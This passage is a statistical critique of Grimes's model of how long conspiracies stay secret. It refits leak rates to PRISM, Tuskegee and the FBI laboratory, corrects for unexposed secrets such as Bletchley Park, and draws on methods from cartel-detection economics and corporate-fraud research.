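As the unit of time shrinks, the formula's results approach those from using Np as the hazard. Np gives the same answer in any unit because halving the period halves both the rate per period and the number of leaks expected in it. Grimes therefore almost removed the error by switching to weeks, though he kept the formula that causes it. Even for his largest imagined plot, with about three million people before adding researchers, the weekly formula uses a hazard of 0.21, compared with an Np of 0.24.

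The yearly formula distorts the results most for secrets kept for a short time. Over six months it cannot give a chance of exposure above 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, however many insiders there are and however likely each is to leak. The ceiling is 22% over three months and 8% over one month. Anyone who applied the 2016 equation to a training run of that length would therefore conclude that it was more likely than not to stay secret, whatever the details of the project.

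### When the errors are harmless

The integral makes no difference if the number of insiders and their leak rate stay constant, and very little if they change slowly compared with the life of the secret, as in Grimes's moon hoax with an ageing staff.

The error in the hazard depends on the size of Np per unit of time. The formula's φ falls short of Np by about 5% when Np is 0.1 per year, 21% when it is 0.5, 37% when it is 1 and 57% when it is 2. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, Np reaches 0.1 with about 24,000 insiders, so his limits on how many people can keep a secret for a given time barely change. The limit for five years, for example, falls from 2,521 people to 2,508. At the highest of his three rates, 2.45 in 10,000, Np reaches 0.1 with about 400 insiders.

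So for a project of a few hundred people, with a steady headcount and a leak rate within Grimes's range, his equation gives almost the right answer, and any serious doubt is about the value of p. The equation can be far off if members are much more likely to talk. If 500 insiders each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of exposing the secret, the yearly formula gives a 39% chance of exposure after six months, while a hazard of Np, here 5 per year, gives 92%.

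## Fitting the leak rate to three exposed programs

Grimes based all of his 2016 forecasts on a leak rate fitted to three exposed programs. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's PRISM program and much of its other surveillance in 2013. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. The service had followed African-American men with syphilis in Alabama since 1932 without telling them their diagnosis, and it later withheld penicillin from them. Frederic Whitehurst, a special agent in the FBI's crime laboratory, exposed unsound forensic work there in 1998.

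### Solving for p

Grimes assumed that each program had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. With a constant number of insiders N, this means that t(1 − (1 − p)^N), the accumulated hazard in his 2016 formula, has to be at least ln 2, or 0.693. Solving for p gives

p ≥ 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

For PRISM, Grimes set N to 30,000 and t to six years. Dividing 0.693 by 6 gives 0.1155, the yearly chance that at least one insider exposes the program. The chance that all 30,000 keep quiet for a year is therefore 0.8845. The 30,000th root of 0.8845 is 0.99999591, the chance that a given insider keeps quiet for a year. Subtracting this from 1 gives the yearly chance that a given insider exposes the program, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 244,000. The same steps give the other two rates.

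| Program | People | Years | Person-years | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 (to 2013) | 180,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 (1947 to 1972) | 167,500 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 (1992 to 1998) | 3,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

PRISM and the FBI case have the same duration here, so the sixtyfold gap between their rates comes entirely from their headcounts of 30,000 and 500.

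### Why the result is not a lower bound

Grimes calls the fitted value a lower bound on p, but it is higher than the true p for any program exposed before its cumulative risk reached 50%. Exposure in his model is random, and by definition half of all programs are exposed that early.

If 1,000 programs each had 30,000 insiders and a true leak rate of one in a million, about 165 of them would be exposed within six years. The fitting equation gives 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ for a program exposed at exactly six years, and more for one exposed sooner, so the supposed lower bound would be at least four times the true rate in all 165 cases. A bound that fails only 5% of the time needs the weaker assumption that the risk of exposure had reached at least 5%. For PRISM, that gives about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, fourteen times lower than the published figure.

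Grimes uses the lowest of the three rates, which gives some protection against overestimating the leak rate. If all three programs shared one rate, the lowest fit would exceed it only if every program was exposed before its chance of exposure reached 50%, which happens one time in eight. But this protection depends on a shared rate, and Grimes expects p to vary markedly between conspiracies, in which case the bound fitted to PRISM applies only to that program.

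### PRISM

The 30,000 people are the NSA's entire staff. Grimes concedes that the share who knew about PRISM was probably much smaller, and says he used the upper figure to keep p low. Robbins objects that this counts every employee as a party to one project, when the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. With 300 insiders instead of 30,000, the fitted rate is 4.09 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the FBI's. The staff count also probably leaves out Snowden, who exposed the program, because he was a contractor.

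The uncertainty about the duration matters less. Published accounts give five or six years, and using five years would raise the rate only to 4.97 × 10⁻⁶.

The secret itself is harder to define. The Grimes paper describes the case as including taps on fiber-optic cables and on the phone calls of allied heads of state, which go well beyond PRISM. Others had already spoken about this kind of surveillance. Hagen lists Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney. Newspapers reported Klein's claim and Congress took it up, but little came of it. Drake alerted Congress first and went to a reporter only after the official channels had failed. The government prosecuted him.

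Klein spoke about a year before the six-year period begins. If the secret is the NSA's mass collection of data in general, it is older than six years, and several people had leaked it without exposing it. If the secret is PRISM alone, those earlier leaks don't count, but the thousands of NSA employees who knew nothing of PRISM shouldn't be counted either. The published rate combines PRISM's duration with a headcount that is too large for either secret.

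### Tuskegee

Grimes used 6,700, the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, because he couldn't readily find historical staff numbers. He says this probably substantially overstates the number involved, since the study mainly concerned the much smaller venereal disease division.

He counts 25 years instead of 40 because, in his account, the study became unethical only when doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis and still withheld it. Hagen objects that it was unethical from 1932, because the doctors deceived the men about their illness, experimented on them without their informed consent and kept them from finding out. He also thinks ethics is the wrong test, because the model concerns how long a group can keep a secret, whether or not its members behave ethically. He adds that many of those keeping the secret seem to have gone on believing in the study after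 penicillin arrived.

The choice of duration for Tuskegee affects every forecast in the 2016 paper. Forty years gives a leak rate of 2.61 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than PRISM's. Grimes's rule was to use the lowest rate, so he would have used this one throughout. The time to a 95% chance of exposure would rise from 27 years to 41 for a hoax by climate scientists, from 35 to 54 for one by the CDC and WHO, and from 3.7 to 4.6 for a faked moon landing. Grimes says he uses the largest realistic duration in every case, but he doesn't for Tuskegee. Hagen suspects that he shortened the period because a shorter one suited his thesis, though there is no need to assume that.

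The doctors also published their results in medical journals while the study was running. The men didn't know what was being done to them, but any physician who read the articles could have known. It is therefore unclear whether the headcount should include only the people who ran the study, a small part of one division, or everyone who knew enough to raise the alarm, including readers across the profession.

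Some people raised ethical questions about the study in the mid-1960s, years before it was exposed in 1972, and Buxtun tried repeatedly before he succeeded. A group of African-American professionals, including Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, wrote an editorial against the study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. According to the historian Susan Reverby, whom Hagen quotes, nothing happened. So the 25 years reflect how long a complaint took to reach somebody who would act on it, at least as much as they reflect anyone's willingness to keep quiet.

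### The FBI laboratory

For the FBI case, Grimes counted the whole forensic staff, about 500 people by a modern estimate, because Whitehurst's disclosures covered problems across the department. The best-documented part of the scandal, the microscopic comparison of hairs, involved 28 analysts, and a later review by the FBI and the Department of Justice found that at least 26 of them had given misleading testimony. Putting 28 people into the equation instead of 500 makes the rate about 18 times higher, 4.4 × 10⁻³, or one in 230 per person per year.

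The starting date matters nearly as much. The laboratory opened in 1932, and counting from then gives 66 years and a rate of 2.11 × 10⁻⁵. Grimes reasonably rejects this, because the early staff are unlikely to have known that their methods were unsound. He starts in 1992 instead, because the FBI was aware of the problem once Whitehurst began writing to his superiors that year. Whitehurst had sent several hundred letters by 1997, and his superiors ignored him.

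The six years run from the whistleblower's first complaints to his success, so they measure how long it took a man who was already trying to expose the problem. They leave out any earlier years in which insiders knew and said nothing, which are the years that matter most for a leak model. Whitehurst's difficulties continued after the letters. Hagen writes that after going to the Department of Justice, Whitehurst lost his job and faced attacks on his credibility, and that his vindication took ten years.

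The table collects the fitted rates for these choices, all from the same equation.

| Program | Inputs | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 people, 6 years (published) | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PRISM | 30,000 people, 5 years | 4.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PRISM | 300 people, 6 years | 4.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 people, 25 years (published) | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 people, 40 years | 2.61 × 10⁻⁶ |
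| FBI | 500 people, 6 years (published) | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FBI | 500 people, 66 years | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FBI | 28 people, 6 years | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |

The highest of these is about 1,700 times the lowest. Some rows are more plausible than others, but someone has given a reason for each duration and headcount, except the exact figure of 300, which stands in for Robbins's "hundreds."

### A rate per employee

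Overcounting the people in a fitted case does less damage than the table suggests if the forecast overcounts in the same way. Suppose only 30 of the 30,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM. The fitted rate would then be 4.1 × 10⁻³, a thousand times the published one. Hagen thinks the figure of 411,000 for the moon hoax could likewise be about a thousand times too high, because perhaps a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal the hoax. If 411 insiders leak at the new rate, the formula gives 3.68 years to a 95% chance of exposure, the same as the published result.

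The two objections cancel because the forecast depends on the ratio of the headcounts, and 411 to 30 is the same ratio as 411,000 to 30,000. They don't cancel if a larger share of one organization knows the secret. If 300 people knew about PRISM and 411 knew about the hoax, the forecast rises to about 19 years.

So the figure of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ is a rate per employee of an agency that has a secret. The rate per insider must be higher, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more. Multiplying the published figure by the number of insiders will therefore underestimate the chance of a leak. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, describes how to extend the method to new conspiracy theories by keeping p at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ and estimating the number of people afresh each time. The fitted rate makes sense only if that estimate includes whole workforces, as Grimes's headcounts do.

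Which organization to count is also unclear. Hagen points out that institutions sit inside other institutions. NASA is part of the federal government, but nobody would count the whole government as part of the moon hoax. Grimes counts a whole agency for PRISM and Tuskegee but only one department for the FBI. The FBI as a whole employs tens of thousands of people. If Grimes had counted 30,000 of them, the FBI rate would have been 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, the same as PRISM's.

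### Dentith's and Hagen's objections

Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that none of the three exposures came from a conspirator. Whitehurst revealed fraud he had taken no part in. Snowden discovered a program run by other people. Buxtun learned of the study through his job and went to the press because his managers didn't take his worries seriously. In a passage that Hagen quotes, Dentith concludes that the examples "fail to capture the very thing he wants to measure".

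Hagen broadly agrees with this objection but finds a flaw in it. All three men worked inside the institutions concerned, and Grimes could fairly reply that such people are more likely than outsiders to come across a secret. The men became insiders to the secret when they discovered it, so the objection becomes a question of whom to count, and N would have to include everyone who might stumble on the secret. Hagen thinks this number is the relevant one but "hopelessly vague and immeasurable". It also has little to do with the size of the institution, since presumably fewer people could have discovered the extent of the NSA's spying than could have learned of a study with published results.

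The people who designed and ran these programs seem to have kept quiet, and colleagues who came across the programs exposed them. If that is typical, Dentith's point implies that willing participants may leak much less often than the fitted rate p suggests, and most of the risk may come from people nobody chose for the work. Dentith adds that many participants in a conspiracy may not know that they are taking part. Some NSA staff may not have known that the data they processed had been illegally obtained, and FBI agents who relied on the forensic evidence may never have heard that it was dubious.

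Hagen and Robbins also doubt that the cases are typical. Snowden took extraordinary risks and brought documentary proof, which the earlier NSA whistleblowers had lacked. The FBI scandal arose from routine bad practice at a fairly low level, not from a plan directed from above. All three programs were American and belonged to large institutions, and two were in law enforcement or security, where keeping secrets is part of the job and the consequences of revealing them are extreme. None was as small as ten or twenty people. Kloptdatwel asks what the rate would have been with other examples. The FBI case alone gives a rate sixty times the PRISM rate, which suggests that it could have been almost anything.

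Hagen ends with what he calls a simple proof that the analysis is invalid. By Grimes's own headcount, 6,700 people kept the Tuskegee study going for 40 years, so Hagen argues that no mathematics can justify dismissing a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age. He is only partly right. At the PRISM rate, the formula gives 6,700 people a 34% chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so Tuskegee is an unremarkable outcome in the model. The case shows that such a secret can last but gives little idea of how often one does, and it does not affect the forecasts for hundreds of thousands of people.

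### What Grimes and his editor answered

In the paper, Grimes called the ambiguity in the headcounts "considerable and unavoidable" and pointed out that overcounting favors the conspirators. That is a good answer to the charge that he counted too many people, but it doesn't address the FBI clock, which starts late and so pushes p up, or the chance that a program happened to be exposed early. It also works only for showing that hoaxes fail, because a deliberately biased rate is no use to a planner who wants to know the actual risk.

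His one reply in the thread that nmrqip started is about the formula. Bauch, the handling editor, responded about the data after Robbins wrote there that nobody could derive a general value from three numbers when one of them was over 50 times larger than the others. Bauch argued that three estimates were better than none, that the paper clearly discussed how hard p was to estimate, and that future work could supply more values. These exchanges date from January and February 2016, before Dentith and Hagen published their objections, so they don't cover who exposed the programs or how Tuskegee's 40 years became 25.

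### Refitting the three cases

Bauch's argument raises the question of how much three exposures can establish, even if every headcount and date is correct. The usual way to estimate a constant rate is to choose the value that makes the observed data most probable. If each of N insiders leaks at a rate of p per year, the probability density for exposure at time T is Np × exp(−NpT). This is largest when p equals 1/(NT), or one exposure divided by the person-years before it. For PRISM that is 1/180,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year.

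A 95% interval shows how far the true rate could be from this estimate. At the lower limit, the secret had only a 2.5% chance of being exposed by that date, which requires NpT to be 0.025. At the upper limit, it had only a 2.5% chance of lasting that long, which requires NpT to be 3.69. The upper limit is therefore 146 times the lower one. The ratio is the same for any program, whatever its size or duration, because each exposure is a single observation, even if the program involved thirty thousand people over six years.

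Dividing the three exposures by the programs' combined 350,500 person-years gives the pooled rate. The lower limit of its 95% confidence interval is the rate at which three or more exposures in that many person-years would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would.

| Program | Published p | Refitted p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
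| Tuskegee | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FBI | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| All three, one rate | – | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The pooled rate is about twice the rate Grimes used for his forecasts. Its interval spans a factor of about 12 and includes his rate. The interval reflects only random variation in when the programs were exposed. It doesn't account for errors in the headcounts and dates, or for programs that were never exposed.

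Pooling also assumes that the three programs had the same leak rate, and the FBI case fits that assumption badly. At a rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, a group of 500 had a 2.5% chance of exposure within six years. The mismatch is not quite conclusive, because any of the three programs could have been the one exposed unusually early. The FBI case supplies 0.9% of the combined person-years, and if the programs shared a rate, the smallest share would be that low about one time in twenty.

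The misfit, like the sixtyfold gap, depends on how many people the FBI case involved. If it involved only the 28 hair analysts, the chance of exposure within six years at a common rate drops to about 0.14%, and a shared rate is hardly believable. If it involved a bureau of 30,000, the pooled rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, the chance is 64%, and the three programs fit a shared rate very well.

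## Correcting for the secrets that were kept

Grimes could fit a leak rate to PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI laboratory only because all three secrets had come out. His data could not include a program that kept its secret. This selection bias makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. An invented example with a known true leak rate shows how large the bias can be.

### What exposed programs alone suggest

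Suppose a government starts 1,000 secret programs, each with a constant 2% a year hazard of exposure. After 50 years, 632 have come out and 368 are still secret. A researcher who knows only about the 632 finds that they stayed secret for 20.9 years on average. A constant hazard equals one divided by the average time to exposure, so she estimates the hazard at 4.8% a year, more than twice the true figure.

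Her average is too short because it leaves out the programs that would have come out in year 60 or year 200. A shorter record makes this worse. After 25 years, she would know of 393 programs that lasted 11.5 years on average, and she would estimate the hazard at 8.7%.

For a true hazard h and a window of W years, the average time to exposure among the programs that come out within the window is

1/h − W/(e^(hW) − 1).

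The term 1/h, 50 years here, is the average she would find if she could wait for every program to come out. The other term is how much the window lowers that average, 29.1 years in the 50-year case. The table gives the hazard she would infer for a range of true values.

| True hazard per year | Share out within 50 years | Hazard inferred, 50-year window | Hazard inferred, 25-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
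| 10% | 99% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 92% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 63% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 39% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The bias is small when the true hazard is high, because almost every secret comes out. A secret that is very unlikely to come out is about equally likely to do so in any year of the window, so the few that do come out have lasted about half the window on average. As the true hazard falls, the hazard inferred from exposed cases alone therefore approaches 2 divided by the length of the window. That is 4% a year for a 50-year window and 8% for a 25-year one, even if 95% of secrets last.

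### Allowing for the window

If the researcher knows how long the window is, she can correct for it. Statisticians call her data truncated, meaning that cases beyond a limit never enter it and she doesn't know how many there are. The correction is to ask how probable each exposure time is, given that the program came out early enough for her to hear of it:

h e^(−ht) / (1 − e^(−hW)).

The top of the fraction is the usual probability density for exposure at time t, and the bottom is the chance of exposure within the window. Multiplying these fractions for all the exposed programs gives the likelihood. The best estimate of h is the value that makes the likelihood largest, which is also the value at which the formula for the average time to exposure matches the average she observed.

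Suppose an analyst knows of four programs, exposed after 5, 12, 26 and 41 years, in a 50-year window. Their average is 21 years, so the naive hazard is 4.8% a year. The truncated likelihood gives 1.95% a year.

But four programs are too few for that much precision. If the last one had come out in year 49 instead of year 41, the estimate would halve to about 1%. If the average reached 25 years, half the window, the estimate would be zero. The 95% interval for the original four runs from zero to almost 10% a year. She would need about fifty exposed programs to tell a hazard of 2% from one close to zero. Grimes had three, and PRISM, whose rate he used, came out six years into a window of about nine. That is past the halfway point, so the truncated estimate from PRISM alone is zero.

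The truncated likelihood corrects for missing cases only by assuming that they are like the ones that came out, so a larger sample doesn't help with programs that would never come out. Suppose 10,000 programs with no chance of exposure ran alongside the original 1,000. The exposed programs would be the same, and the corrected estimate would still be 2%, but the average hazard across all 11,000 programs would be 0.18%.

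### Adding the kept secrets

The better remedy is to find some of the missing programs. A program known to have stayed secret up to a certain date is a censored case: its time to exposure is unknown, but it is longer than the time it has already lasted. With a constant hazard, the probability of lasting c years is e^(−hc), and each kept secret multiplies the likelihood by that amount. The best estimate then becomes very simple:

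h = exposures / total years of secrecy, with kept secrets included.

Of the 1,000 invented programs, the 632 that came out were secret for a total of 13,212 years, and the 368 that did not add another 18,394. Dividing the 632 exposures by all 31,606 years gives 2% a year, the true hazard. In the smaller example, adding three secrets kept for the full 50 years gives four exposures in 234 years, or 1.7% a year. Dividing by person-years instead gives the per-person rate p rather than the hazard for a whole program.

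Britain's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park is the best-known candidate for such a case. Roughly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations near the end of the war, and the British public learned of their success against German ciphers only in 1974, when the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. Counted from 1945, that is about 290,000 person-years of secrecy, nearly as many as the 350,500 in Grimes's three programs together. Including Bletchley Park lowers the pooled leak rate from 8.6 to 4.7 per million person-years.

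Counting a single kept secret can thus almost halve the estimated rate. Bletchley's secrecy isn't especially unlikely under Grimes's own figure, either. At 4.09 in a million, his model gives 10,000 people a 31% chance of keeping a secret for 29 years. Like his headcounts, the 10,000 covers a whole workforce, including many staff who operated machines or filed cards without knowing what the work achieved.

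Small secrets add much less to such a calculation. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency did not announce the work until 1997. Even if 100 people knew, the secret would add about 2,400 person-years, less than 1% of Bletchley's total.

### Kept from whom?

Bletchley also shows how hard it is to be sure that a secret was kept. The British public did not learn about it until the 1970s, but John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Discovery by the public is what matters for a conspiracy theory, but a treaty depends on discovery by a rival government, which in this case took only a few years.

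Venona, the American effort to read Soviet intelligence messages, followed the same pattern. It began in 1943, and the US government declassified it 52 years later, in 1995. But Soviet intelligence had heard of it by the end of the 1940s, from a translator on the project and from the British liaison officer Kim Philby, who was a Soviet agent.

Martin and Mercer (2025) describe a similar problem for employers in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which compares disloyal staff with AI systems that betray their users' trust. They observe that the most capable spies may never be discovered. Organizations then take the lack of evidence to mean there are no spies, and underestimate how much their people give away. Likewise, if some secrets listed as kept in fact reached a foreign government, the estimated leak rate is too low.

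### Why released secrets are a biased sample too

Researchers can count only the kept secrets that officials have chosen to reveal. Officials may release the records of a codebreaking success to mark an anniversary, but keep those of an illegal or embarrassing program closed, or destroy them. Other programs remain secret because their methods are still in use.

The estimate is too high if the list includes a larger share of the exposed programs than of the kept ones, and too low if it includes a smaller share. If the list has all 632 exposed programs in the invented example but only one in ten of the kept ones, the estimate is 4.2%, not much better than ignoring the kept secrets. If it has half of the kept programs, the estimate is 2.8%. A historian who collects famous well-kept secrets might instead list all 368 kept programs and only one in ten of the exposed ones. The estimate would then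 be 0.3%, about a sixth of the true rate.

The formula for censored cases also assumes that the end of observation is unrelated to the risk of exposure. But officials may release a secret because they know a journalist or memoirist is about to publish it. The program was close to exposure, yet it is recorded as a kept secret. This may be part of what happened with Bletchley, because the French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand published his account of the Enigma work in 1973, a year before Winterbotham's book.

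### What economists learned from cartels

Economists who study cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, have worked on the same problem for over thirty years. They need to know the chance of detection to work out fines. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), an application to Peru, traces the standard reasoning to the economist Gary Becker. Under this reasoning, a fine should at least equal the illegal profit divided by the probability of detection, so a cartel that earns 15 million and has a 15% chance of detection should face a fine of at least 100 million.

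The 15% figure goes back to Bryant and Eckard (1991), who estimated in *Price Fixing* that the yearly chance of US authorities indicting a price-fixing conspiracy was at most 13% to 17%. They estimated this from the durations of 184 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. In their model, cartels form and end at constant rates, so durations follow the same exponential curve as in the leak models. Many short cartels and few long ones imply a high rate of ending. Combe and colleagues later used the method on 86 European Commission convictions from 1969 to 2007 and got about 13%, while Ivaldi and colleagues got 24% for more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

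In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, Harrington and Wei (2017) showed that many economists had misread these figures. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because it collapses on its own, for instance when members undercut one another. If the yearly chance of collapse is c and the yearly chance of discovery is d, a cartel lasts another year with probability (1 − c)(1 − d). Data on durations determine only that product, not c or d separately.

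Suppose the product is 0.85, so that 15% of cartels end each year. If cartels never collapse, the authorities catch 15% a year and eventually find them all. If 10% collapse each year, the authorities catch only 5.6% a year, and about 63% of cartels are never caught. If 14% collapse, the authorities catch 1.2% a year, and 92% are never caught. The cartels that come to light have the same distribution of durations in all three cases. For the cartel with a profit of 15 million, the right fine is 100 million in the first case and about 270 million in the second.

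The mistake was common. Harrington and Wei list several papers that treat 15% as the yearly chance of being caught, including an earlier one by Harrington. They also list a court brief that used such estimates to claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, from the Spanish competition authority (CNMC), still describes Bryant and Eckard's range as the chance that US authorities would detect an agreement in a given year.

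The same mistake is possible with secret programs. Suppose programs shut down at 10% a year and outsiders expose them at 2% a year, but never after they close. The exposed programs will have lasted 8.3 years on average. Estimating the exposure rate from that average gives 12% a year, six times the true rate. Correcting for the observation window won't remove this error, because closure cuts short a program's chance to leak.

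Harrington and Wei also tested whether discovered cartels last as long as other cartels. They do if every cartel has the same chances of collapse and discovery, because the authorities then discover the same fraction of cartels at every age. If the chance of discovery varies, easily caught cartels are over-represented among the discovered ones, and since they are short-lived, the average duration is too short. If the chance of collapse varies, fragile cartels tend to collapse before the authorities discover them, so the average is too long. The bias was under 20% in most of their simulations, but about a third in one.

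They then fitted a truncated likelihood to data on 224 American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985. For each year's new cartels, they divided the probability of the observed durations by the probability of discovery within the years the records cover. They concluded that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, and that the average life of discovered cartels is probably within about 10% of the average for all cartels.

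The bias was small because the discovered cartels had lasted 5.8 years on average and the records covered 44 years of discoveries, so the window cut off very little. When Harrington and Wei tried the method on cartels formed between 1985 and 2004, they learned almost nothing, because the records ended before the longer-lived ones could appear. The estimate was just as uninformative when they removed the 43 longest-lasting cartels from the earlier group, but removing every second year's cartels, 103 in all, hardly changed it. The method depends on long-lived cases, so we would learn little from applying it to a list of secret programs that left them out.

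### Firms caught twice

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the 50 fish in the next catch have marks, the marked fish are about a fifth of the population, and the lake holds about 500. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a version of this method to European cartels, treating each year of enforcement as a new catch. His data cover 110 cases and 492 firms, 94 of which were repeat offenders.

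The information comes from the gaps. If the European Commission caught a firm in the first year, missed it in the second and caught it again in the third, the firm was still available to catch in the second year, so that year counts as a miss. If nobody catches it in the fourth year, it may have stopped colluding or merely have evaded the Commission. With s as the yearly chance that a firm remains catchable and d as the yearly chance of detection, the probability of this history after the first catch is

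s(1 − d) × sd × [(1 − s) + s(1 − d)].

The sum in square brackets covers the two explanations for the final silence. Ormosi chose the values of s and d that made the firms' histories most probable, letting d vary by year. The estimated chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years from 1985 to 2005, and often below 10%. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 firms and the period to 2009.

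Ormosi treats these figures as an upper bound, because firms that the Commission has never caught are presumably at least as hard to catch as those it has. They are also yearly figures, although the paper's abstract says that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered". A firm that colludes for six years with a 15% chance of detection each year has a 62% chance of being caught at some point. Davies and Ormosi used simulations to estimate the harm cartels do instead of their number. On their cautious assumptions, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total harm.

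### The auditor that collapsed

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to look directly at cases that would normally stay hidden. Andersen audited the energy company Enron and collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came out. All its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts carefully, as did regulators, investors and journalists. These clients came under scrutiny because Andersen had audited them, whether or not anyone suspected them.

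The closer examination found three times as much fraud at former Andersen clients as at other companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If both groups had been committing fraud at the same rate beforehand, and the closer examination found every fraud, then ordinary scrutiny finds one in three. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this reasoning in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

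The estimate is a lower bound on the hidden share, because the new auditors may have missed some frauds too. If they found only three-quarters of them, ordinary scrutiny finds a quarter, not a third. But this assumes that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. If they cheated more, some of the extra fraud found among them was due to that rather than to the extra scrutiny, and the hidden share is smaller than two-thirds.

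### Using these methods on governments

Harrington and Wei suggest that their analysis could extend to drug gangs and counterfeiting rings, and Ormosi mentions corruption and tax evasion. Secret state programs are harder to study because there are fewer of them and their dates and headcounts are uncertain.

Capture-recapture looks the least promising. It needs many actors whom outsiders have caught more than once, and only a few intelligence agencies qualify. A variant that compares two lists might be feasible. If journalists had uncovered 40 programs and a defector had described 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. But this works only if the lists are independent, and a defector's revelations usually send journalists after the same programs. Ormosi faced a milder version of this problem, since one raid can uncover several cartels. Snowden's documents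 revealed many NSA programs at once, and counting these as separate exposures would greatly overstate the amount of independent data.

The duration methods need start dates, end dates and exposure dates for dozens of programs, including long-lived ones. End dates matter because closures misled users of Bryant and Eckard's estimate. These data would let a researcher estimate the hazard of exposure for programs that are eventually exposed, but not for a group that never is.

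The most useful data would be a complete register. Several European countries, including Finland and Sweden, once allowed cartels but required them to register with the government, so economists can study whole populations of them. Governments keep similar records of their own classified programs. A reviewer with access to an agency's register for, say, 1950 to 1980 could count the programs, their staff and the number exposed, then publish the totals without naming any program. Because the register lists programs whether or not they succeeded, dividing exposures by person-years would give an estimate free of the selection that affects both newspapers and official releases.

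If no government cooperates, the Andersen design is the best substitute. It requires an event that opens a state's files for reasons unrelated to any particular secret, such as a lost war or a revolution. UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a much larger uranium-enrichment effort than outsiders had known about. Researchers would identify the programs revealed by the files and inspectors, and the share that foreign governments already knew about would estimate the share that normally comes out. Such events are rare, and a defeated dictatorship may have kept its secrets better than most governments do.

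### The argument that successes are invisible

Philosophers came to this problem through the claim that conspiracies tend to fail. Hagen builds on David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. We can count the exposed conspiracies but not the total, so we can't say what fraction fails. Coady adds that we know governments regularly run clandestine operations. Hagen infers that many of these succeed, since they presumably go on all the time and only a few come out.

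Lee Basham, whom Hagen quotes, suggests that undiscovered conspiracies differ from known ones because members of higher-placed and better-developed conspiracies have more experience in controlling information and in discrediting or buying off those who might talk. His philosophical argument parallels Harrington and Wei's result that, when the chance of discovery varies, the clumsy are over-represented among those who get caught.

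The other side relies on what people know about bureaucracies. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that conspiracy theories overestimate the competence and discretion of officials, and that in open societies government action rarely stays secret for long. The philosopher Brian Keeley says that even military and intelligence agencies are "plagued with leaks and rumors". He finds it impossible to believe that federal agents could have been behind the Oklahoma City bombing without any of them telling someone. Hagen answers that this is only incredulity, and that we have no idea how many such secrets people tell a spouse or friend who never repeats them.

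Coady is right that exposed cases can't show how many conspiracies there were in total, as the example with 10,000 leakproof programs illustrates. But that doesn't mean many conspiracies stay hidden, and Hagen goes too far in saying that we cannot know how many do. Dyck and colleagues estimated the hidden share of corporate fraud, which is just as invisible in ordinary times. Anyone can also count the secrets that governments kept for decades and then released, though these are a biased sample. Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed.

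The missing cases matter more when the group is small. If NASA's 411,000 employees had all known of a moon hoax since 1969, an even chance of still keeping the secret in 2016 would require a leak rate of about 3.6 in 100 million. Lowering the pooled rate that far would take nearly 290 kept secrets as large and as long as Bletchley's. Selection bias alone is therefore unlikely to make the hoax plausible, though a much smaller headcount might. For 6,700 people over 40 years, the pooled rate gives a 10% chance that the secret lasts, and adding Bletchley alone to the pool raises it to 29%.

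## When insiders differ, wait, or leak without exposing anything

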